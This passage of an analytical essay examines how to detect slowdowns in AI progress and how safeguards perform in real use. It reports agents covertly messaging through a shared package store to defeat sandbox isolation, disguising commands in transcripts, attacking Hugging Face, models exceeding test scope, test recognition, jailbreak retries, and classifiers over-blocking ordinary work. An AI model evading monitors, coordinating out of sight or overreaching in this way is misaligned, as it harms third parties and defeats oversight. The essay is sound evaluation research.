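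Smaller slowdowns take much longer to appear. A 25% cut in pace would take 16 months to reach the same threshold, and a 10% cut would take 40. More frequent measurements help somewhat. An evaluator who tested a new model every month and fitted a trend to all the results could detect the halving after about six months, assuming independent errors and a known starting level.

Real figures for the ECI are similar. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and its ranges for recent models extend about three points to either side. If three points is the smallest gap an evaluator can trust, halving the pace would be detectable after about five months, and slowing it by a tenth would be detectable after two years. Postponing all progress by six weeks would leave the frontier 1.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's six-week delay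 to pretraining, which Lifland thinks slowed progress by two or three days, would lower it by about a tenth of a point, which no index could detect.

### When the baseline speeds up

The example assumed that the company would otherwise have kept to one unit a month. Suppose instead that AI help would have raised its pace steadily from one unit a month to two over the following year. The promise still halves whatever the pace would have been. An evaluator who compares the results with the old trend gets the last column:

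| Months after the promise | Real shortfall with a steady baseline | Real shortfall with a rising baseline | Apparent shortfall against the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

After a year the promise has removed nine units of progress, but the evaluator sees a shortfall of only three. If the baseline then levels off at two units a month, the company continues at one, which is its old pace, so the apparent shortfall stays at three. It never reaches the four units needed, even though the promise is working perfectly.

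The baseline rate of AI progress has already changed at least once. The ECI frontier advanced by only about eight points a year before April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. It also warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of the change is uncertain too.

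### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent shift comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw data on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In its 5 November report, METR compared AECI growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate is a doubling, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

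METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because they answered quickly and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. The perplexity of OpenAI's models also began to fall much faster in 2026, but Pachocki attributes that mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

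The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain in real work. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, and personally agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

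Even with about the best access available, METR's interval is wide. If Anthropic slowed by a fifth, its pace would fall from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.5 times, which is still within that interval. The uncertainty about the baseline matters even more. If Anthropic's measured pace returned to the old rate next year, that would be a 23% slowdown if the baseline were 1.3 times the old rate, 50% if it were double and 67% if it were triple.

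### Models the public hasn't seen

The acceleration was hard to see without access to unreleased models. thezvi notes that the public models alone were consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 after adding the newest internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the charts Kaplan published end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

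Public scores therefore reveal a slowdown late. If a company releases its models four months after finishing them, a slowdown that begins in January can't affect public scores before May. In the earlier example, this delay would extend the eight-month wait to a year.

The public trend can also be distorted if a company changes how long it waits between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a company halves its pace in January, when its latest public model is one it finished six months earlier. By July, it has shortened that gap to three months. Over that half year, its public model has advanced by six months of work at full speed and three at half speed, which equals 7.5 months of progress at the old pace instead of the usual six. Progress appears to have sped up by a quarter. If a company instead held its models back for longer, public progress would appear to slow even if its research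 had not. To correct for this, an evaluator needs to know when each model finished training and how it scored at that time, including models the company never releases.

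## How safeguards perform in real use

Models already in use can do harm even if AI progress slows, so their safeguards have to work outside the laboratory. Companies mostly report how a safeguard did in a test. Such tests don't measure whether anyone acts when the safeguard raises an alarm. They also leave out downtime and gaps in coverage, which reduced the effective yield of the filter in the first section.

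### From policy to effect

Suppose a company has a classifier that looks for harmful requests, and 1,000 of them arrive in a month. The classifier runs all month without an outage and checks 95% of these requests. It catches 90% of the harmful requests it checks, a rate known as its recall. In 80% of the cases it catches, an automatic block or a human reviewer then stops the harm in time.

| Step | Rate | Harmful requests lost at this step | Harmful requests left |
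|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier covers the traffic | 95% | 50 | 950 |
| It is switched on and working | 100% | 0 | 950 |
| It detects the harm | 90% | 95 | 855 |
| The response stops the harm | 80% | 171 | 684 |

A test report would give a figure of 90% for the safeguard, because tests usually measure only recall. In real use the safeguard stops 68% of the harm, before subtracting any harm that moves to other models.

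The company's engineers would probably work on recall, since that is the number in the report. But raising recall from 90% to 99% would bring the total to only 75%, while raising the response rate from 80% to 95% would bring it to 81%.

Companies rarely publish all four rates for the same safeguard. The evidence for each step comes from different companies and incidents, so nobody can simply multiply the rates together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence on the risks of AI as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, complains of "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps" in risk management.

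### What the safeguard doesn't cover

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where safeguards on the developer's servers don't cover it. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, concludes that content moderation isn't feasible for such deployments. It adds that the filters included with open models are vulnerable and that users can easily reverse safety training. The developer also can't see how many people use the downloaded copies or for what, so it can't calculate its safeguards' coverage, and a figure of 95% for its own website wouldn't apply to those copies.

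When a customer has a zero data retention contract, a classifier can still check their conversations live, but nobody can later search them for a newly discovered type of misuse or for a pattern that shows up only across many conversations. The company may truthfully count this traffic as covered by its safeguards even though it gets less protection than the rest.

Safeguards can also have gaps when a company uses its own models internally. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in says the company's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads. The break-in came from a research workload in which agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that would normally block such work.

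Evaluators have good reason to turn safeguards off when they want to know what a model can do if someone gets around its protections, because a model that refuses every task would look less capable than it is. But these tests also give a highly capable model a dangerous task without the usual protection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled and with internet access, which was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

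That is 21% of the runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. This rate doesn't apply to customers, who use the model with its safeguards on. The coverage figure should still include such runs, even though they are a tiny share of total traffic, because they carry much more risk than an average conversation.

### Isolation that wasn't working

A company can turn on a safeguard, configure it correctly, and still not get the protection it expects. The best-documented example is the isolation of OpenAI's agents, each of which was supposed to work in a separate sandbox with no contact with the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later took part in the attack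 on Hugging Face.

The agents could communicate without breaking out of their sandboxes. They could all install software packages from Artifactory, a shared store that did not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could create a directory there with a message as the directory's name, and other agents could read it. Someone who inspected the sandboxes one at a time could have found nothing wrong with any of them.

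The count of 1,200 participants covers the main message board up to 13 July 2026. METR warns that its data omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the participants were at most about 12% of them. If the true share was 5%, a reviewer reading ten randomly chosen agents' records would have had a 60% chance of seeing no participants.

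It would have been more efficient to test the isolation directly by trying to pass a harmless message between sandboxes through every service they shared. OpenAI says it is now adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work as intended. A company can test a misuse filter the same way, by sending it a known harmful request every hour and recording whether the filter blocks it. This measures how much of the time the filter was working. Attestation can also prove which software was running, but the correct software may still have a vulnerability like the one in Artifactory.

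### Detection in long conversations

Some of the most serious conversations are longer than most tests of a safeguard. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its training.

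That October, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that its latest model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations selected because they were likely to cause failures. This is a considerable improvement if 95% is the share of whole conversations without a failure, but much less reassuring if it is the share of individual responses. A model with a 95% chance of getting each response right would have only a 36% chance of getting through 20 difficult responses without a failure, assuming that failures are independent. Long conversations would therefore fail more often than short ones even if the model's safety training never degraded.

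OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower. But in December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* still listed longer interactions among the areas where the company was expanding its tests.

Agents have a similar problem with long tasks. OpenAI found that the longer its models could work on an ExploitGym task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. Task difficulty also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. An evaluation that used only solvable tasks and short time limits would have measured a much lower rate of misbehaviour, and evaluators would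 have had no reason to doubt the result.

For some harms, developers can't measure recall properly. Kale and colleagues point out that generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even to test a filter. Developers either test with related but legal content or don't test at all. Even if a filter scores 99% on the legal content, its recall on the illegal material remains unknown.

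A monitor also depends on accurate transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made it look in places as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. METR saw this only on a small scale, but even a monitor that recognised every dangerous command in a transcript could have missed one disguised this way.

### From alert to response

OpenAI received several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

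The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which failed on 4 July. Responders discovered afterwards that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages, and they attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

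Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's tools raised the alert that led to the discovery three days later. Both the June and the July alerts would count as successes in a table of detection rates, but neither prevented the attack. Nobody stopped the run after the June alert, and the attack was over by the time of the July one.

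OpenAI has since set itself deadlines. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The value of such a deadline depends on how fast the harm develops. Suppose that a response takes the full hour and that harmful episodes last two hours on average, with the lengths following an exponential distribution. The response will then arrive before the end of

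e^(−1/2) ≈ 61%

of them. If agents become four times as fast and the average episode takes half an hour, that falls to e^(−2), or about 14%. The response rate would have collapsed although the staff were as quick as before and the monitor missed nothing. For fast-moving harms, a safeguard has to block the action first and let a person review it afterwards.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. As with the classifiers for hidden training, methods work best against behaviour their designers have already seen. The claim also doesn't cover whether staff would act on an alert. Those who saw the June alert had enough information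 to stop the run and chose not to.

### Replaying real conversations

A company has to estimate how a new model will behave before the model can cause harm, so it has to extrapolate from tests. Starting from real use can make these tests more realistic. OpenAI takes conversations with customers, removes identifying details, and asks a new model to continue from the same point. It can then compare several models on identical material, which ordinary monitoring doesn't allow because users and tasks keep changing.

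Replaying an agent's work is harder, since the new model may run a command that the old one didn't. OpenAI has another model invent a plausible result, using the recorded results and a snapshot of the code. An invented result may contradict an earlier one, and a capable model can notice the contradiction. OpenAI gives no figures for how accurately these replays predict behaviour after release.

AISI has tried something similar with anonymised summaries of its own staff's coding tasks. Its testing software, built on Anthropic's open-source testing framework Petri, imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in this software than in Petri. Running real tasks through the software also let AISI separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings.

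The most direct check is to compare a test with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this for six OpenAI models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They tested whether agents respected warnings they came across during a task, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

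The test overestimated how often the models would fail in real use, though most people would have expected it to underestimate this. A test can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Companies still can't relax, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and covered one kind of behaviour. The test was useful for ranking models, since those that scored better in it also tended to do better in real use.

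### Estimating rare failures

A small test can easily miss a failure that happens once in a million requests. If a model fails in none of 10,000 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million similar requests could have 30,000 failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to look further in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Instead of recording whether each query produced a harmful answer, they estimated the probability that it would, even when that probability was tiny. A few queries in any large set are much riskier than the rest. The researchers found that the probability for the riskiest query rises predictably as the set grows, approximately as

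−log(p) = C × n^(−k)

where p is the highest probability among n queries, and C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the test results. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator measures the first two rows below and forecasts the others:

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
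| 100 million | about 1 in 460 |

The evaluator could warn that a harmful answer was likely to appear at scale without having seen one. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, at up to 1,000 times the number of queries used to make them. The forecast in the last row extends to 10,000 times that number, so it is less certain.

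The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the ones in the test. This is reasonable for ordinary users, but someone trying to get around a safeguard will keep changing the request until it works. Their riskiest query may be far riskier than the riskiest of 100 million ordinary ones. A forecast from ordinary traffic is therefore better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

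### Studying live traffic

A company can examine how people use its model, but employees who read random conversations would violate users' privacy and see very little of the total. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without private details and then group similar ones. Analysts see descriptions of groups with enough different users, not the conversations themselves.

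Clio found misuse that checking conversations one at a time would probably miss, such as a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce search engine spam. It also exposed errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers, which had overlooked some harmful translation requests and flagged harmless conversations about combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Searching for harmful conversations independently of a classifier can help estimate the classifier's real recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches. Recall is otherwise hard to estimate because nobody has a complete list of those conversations. Suppose the search finds 500 harmful conversations, and the classifier had caught 400 of them. The classifier's recall is then about 80%. If it caught 800 harmful conversations in all, there were probably about 1,000, including some that neither method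 found.

The estimate will be too high if both methods miss the same things. For example, two systems built on similar language models might both fail to recognise a request in an unusual code, and their agreement on everything else would make the classifier look better than it is.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these extrapolations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This assumption is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often and also exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the same test.

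Knowing that it is being evaluated does not necessarily change how a model behaves. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents they were being evaluated, the agents' performance did not change significantly. Performance changed a great deal when the researchers told them what the evaluation was for, improving if the stated purpose was correct and getting worse if it was not.

The same pattern appeared when the agents had to guess. Infobae reports that in 57% to 84% of test cases the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. A developer who saw only the overall success rate of 46% might conclude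 that the models were careless about warnings, when part of the problem was that they had misunderstood the test.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the direction and size of the resulting error in its safety score depend on the model's prediction of what the evaluator wants. Both can change with the next model, so an evaluator can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

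Anthropic publishes more than most companies about how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior, but less about what the effect is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity. A judging model found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

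The omission can matter a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts in such an audit, and awareness of being tested influenced 43% of all the transcripts. If awareness suppressed misbehaviour in all of those, the rate without it could be as high as 44%. If awareness caused the misbehaviour, as a wrong guess about the test's purpose might, the rate without it could be zero. Both extremes are unlikely, but the 1% doesn't rule out either. To narrow the range, Anthropic could suppress the internal signs of awareness and rerun the same cases, or compare the cases with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

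### How much harm safeguards prevent

There is good evidence that safeguards make misuse harder. Red-teamers at AISI look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold from one generation of models to the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get around the protections of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work will deter many casual users but may not deter a determined group, and once someone publishes a method, others can use it with almost no effort.

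Safeguards also seem to work well against misbehaviour by the model itself. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack computers outside its assigned task in ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate with the software and instructions that Codex customers get was less than 1% of the rate with the plainer research set-up. In a separate experiment, a model that Codex can use to review risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

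A reduction of that size makes coverage more important. Suppose the production set-up cuts the rate of misbehaviour by 99% but applies to only 95% of equally risky runs. Total misbehaviour falls by 94%, and the 5% of runs without the set-up cause 84% of what remains. Improving the set-up further would achieve little, while extending it to half of the uncovered runs would cut the remaining misbehaviour by about 42%.

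Measurements from live traffic are closer to a safeguard's real effect. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65%. Few other safeguards have this kind of before-and-after comparison on real conversations. But OpenAI set the standards and did the measuring, and a better response doesn't always change what happens to the person.

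Counts of actual harm are harder to interpret. Kale and colleagues cite figures from the main American hotline for child sexual exploitation, which received more than 440,000 reports involving AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. The increase could come from more abuse, more thorough searching by companies, or both, so a better detector may raise the count while reducing the harm.

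A safeguard's effect is hard to measure partly because, as OpenAI notes, when a safeguard blocks an action, the company learns less about what the model would have done without it. A company could run a new filter for a week without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked and what happened instead. That would be irresponsible for the most dangerous requests, but for those the company could leave the old filter on and count only the additional cases the new one finds.

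## Why each further safeguard adds less

A company whose filter already stops most misuse can make the filter stricter, add a second one, or use more compute on every check. Each of these usually helps less the more the company has already done. By contrast, each further percentage point cut from research compute gains more time than the last.

### Rare harms and strict filters

A classifier gives every request a score for how harmful it looks, and the company chooses the score above which it flags a request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, most flags are false, as with the alarms for hidden training. Take a hypothetical service with a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate:

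harmful requests caught = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

harmless requests flagged = 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

share of flags that are correct = 9,000 / 1,009,000 ≈ 0.9%

To raise recall, the company has to lower the threshold into a range of scores where nearly all requests are harmless. The next table assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width.

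| Recall | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests flagged per day | False flags for each additional harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 million | 110 |
| 95% | 500 | 3.2 million | 4,400 |
| 99% | 100 | 20 million | 43,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 million | 880,000 |

Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get a false flag about every 50 days at 90% recall, every two or three days at 99%, and twice a day at 99.9%.

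Human review doesn't solve the problem. A reviewer who spends a minute on each flag gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 2,100 reviewers at 90% recall and more than 42,000 at 99%. If it raised recall to 99% but kept 2,100 reviewers, and they picked flags at random, they would see about 490 harmful requests a day instead of 9,000. If they started with the highest scores, they would read the same million flags as before and find no additional harmful requests.

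Anthropic ran into this trade-off with its first classifiers of this kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single method that made it answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it.

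An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, though that figure is imprecise because it represents about 19 of 5,000 conversations. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Anthropic has since chosen to accept many false flags on its most capable public models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, to be more certain of catching similar requests that are harmful. For cybersecurity, the margin includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find, and the classifiers can also block ordinary debugging.

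Anthropic widened the margin in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier probably prevented little harm. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but its tests included competitors' models, so others could check those results. The classifier may still have been worthwhile, since the government lifted the export controls on 30 June.

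### Filters that miss the same things

If one filter misses 10% of harmful requests, it seems natural to add another that also misses 10%. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the formula is

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second filter then stops 45% of what the first let through, when its test score suggested it would stop 90%.

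More filters of the same kind help even less. The table uses a beta-binomial model, in which some requests are harder than others for every filter.

| Number of filters | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Requests that get past two correlated filters are mostly those that are hard for all such filters to catch. The correlation matters more when an attacker looks for these requests than it does in ordinary traffic.

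Sharma and colleagues used a sample of their red-teamers' requests to measure how much each layer of the prototype contributed. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. A classifier on the user's input reduced this to 2%, and another on the model's output reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

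Safety training removed two percentage points, the input classifier 12 and the output classifier 1.5, so the gains did not shrink steadily from layer to layer. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that reached it, but its gain was small because few did.

Two filters can also miss the same harmful exchange because neither checks all of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a later version of Anthropic's pair could miss exchanges that were recognisably harmful only when the question and answer were read together. One classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer, so improving either one would not have fixed this. A single classifier that checked both together halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious weaknesses, but it used 50% more compute than the pair.

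### Many attempts

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as an auditor's random checks, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one attempt gets through and n is the number of attempts. A filter that fails 0.1% of the time gives an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts a 63% chance of success. If the company cuts the failure rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts again has a 63% chance. Attempts are easy to automate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test by AISI in which a system that had refused a dangerous request complied after thousands of automated prompts.

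Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose the 0.1% is an average in which a tenth of requests have a 1% chance of getting through and the rest have none. An attacker who tries one randomly chosen request 1,000 times then succeeds only about 10% of the time. But attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success over time. A test that sends each request once can't distinguish these cases.

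A company can also detect repeated attempts. If each failed attempt carries a 1% risk that the company bans the account, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban, however many attempts they planned. They may open another account, but that takes time and may cost money. A company with a good filter may therefore gain more from catching repeated failures than from improving the filter slightly more.

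### How long an expert needs

AISI found the 40-fold increase in the time experts need to get past safeguards by comparing two models released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily. According to AISI, an expert broke the first model in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. Part of the increase therefore reflects whether someone had already published a working method.

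The effort needed to break safeguards varies greatly by subject and type of model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that it takes about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A single figure for how well a company's safeguards resist attack can therefore hide large gaps. AISI found that a model's capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well it resists attack. It attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defences, so buyers shouldn't expect a more capable model to be safer.

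Expert hours are easier to interpret than a percentage of blocked attacks because they can be converted into money. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, the cost of breaking the model would have risen from about $33 to $1,400. But the number of hours depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that works against the best-defended systems, so hours of manual work may overstate a safeguard's strength.

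More recent figures don't show whether the improvement has continued. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier test took seven hours, but it covered a different subject, and AISI did not name the models it tested.

AISI argues that strong safeguards are worth having even though they eventually fail, because they delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this "adaptation buffer" to prepare, but it lasts only until someone else releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

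### What each check costs

The improved 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, slightly more than the 20% OpenAI estimates for monitoring its own agents. A company uses this extra compute on all the traffic it checks, almost all of which is harmless. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1.

Checks also take time. One way to make a classifier more accurate is to have it write out its reasoning before it decides. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that does this and found that it took more than ten times as long as two alternatives without being more accurate. It took 792 milliseconds per request and had an average F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) of 84.0. Their own method, which keeps the reasoning in the model's internal state and writes an explanation only when an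 auditor wants one, took 57 milliseconds and scored 84.9. Another classifier of the same size that didn't reason at all took 64 milliseconds and scored 84.5 in its better configuration.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a check on some of these requests can slow a response or lead the product to withhold it. An earlier version of the page said that users could retry with a faster model, but that this model might be less able to handle complex requests.

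### A weaker model for flagged requests

In 2026 companies began to send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced in June that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, but they would flag requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which GPT-5.2 may answer requests that look like hacking. OpenAI expects this rerouting to affect a very small part of traffic.

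Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests about building frontier models without telling the user. After a day of protest, it decided to switch models openly instead. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). If the weakening had stayed hidden, users could not have measured how much it affected their work, and researchers testing the model could not have known which answers it had affected.

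The average of under 5% is a poor guide for people who work in the restricted fields. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch in the first days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls from 93% to 56% if refusals count as failures, which implies that the safeguards blocked roughly 40% of the questions.

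Users lose less performance if they accept the weaker model's answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of those diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the difference in pass rates doesn't reliably measure the performance lost by diverting them. Two versions of one model with different safeguards allow a closer comparison. Kelly reports on a software vendor's blog that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its normal safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the version for trusted users, scored 60.9%.

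Diverting flagged users to the weaker model reduces the loss from each false flag, so a company can use a stricter filter. If the Agents' Last Exam figures are typical, a diverted user loses about a quarter of the value of the answer instead of all of it. The company can then justify flagging requests that are only a quarter as likely to be harmful. But in the first table of this section, the number of false flags per additional catch rises about tenfold or more from each row to the next, so a fourfold reduction in the loss per false flag isn't enough to justify moving even one row further.

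Anthropic has also reduced false flags. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, though professional work in fields such as virology and drug development is still switched. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. An independent tester still saw Fable 5.2 switch to Opus 4.8 when asked for a plan to protect an application from attack.

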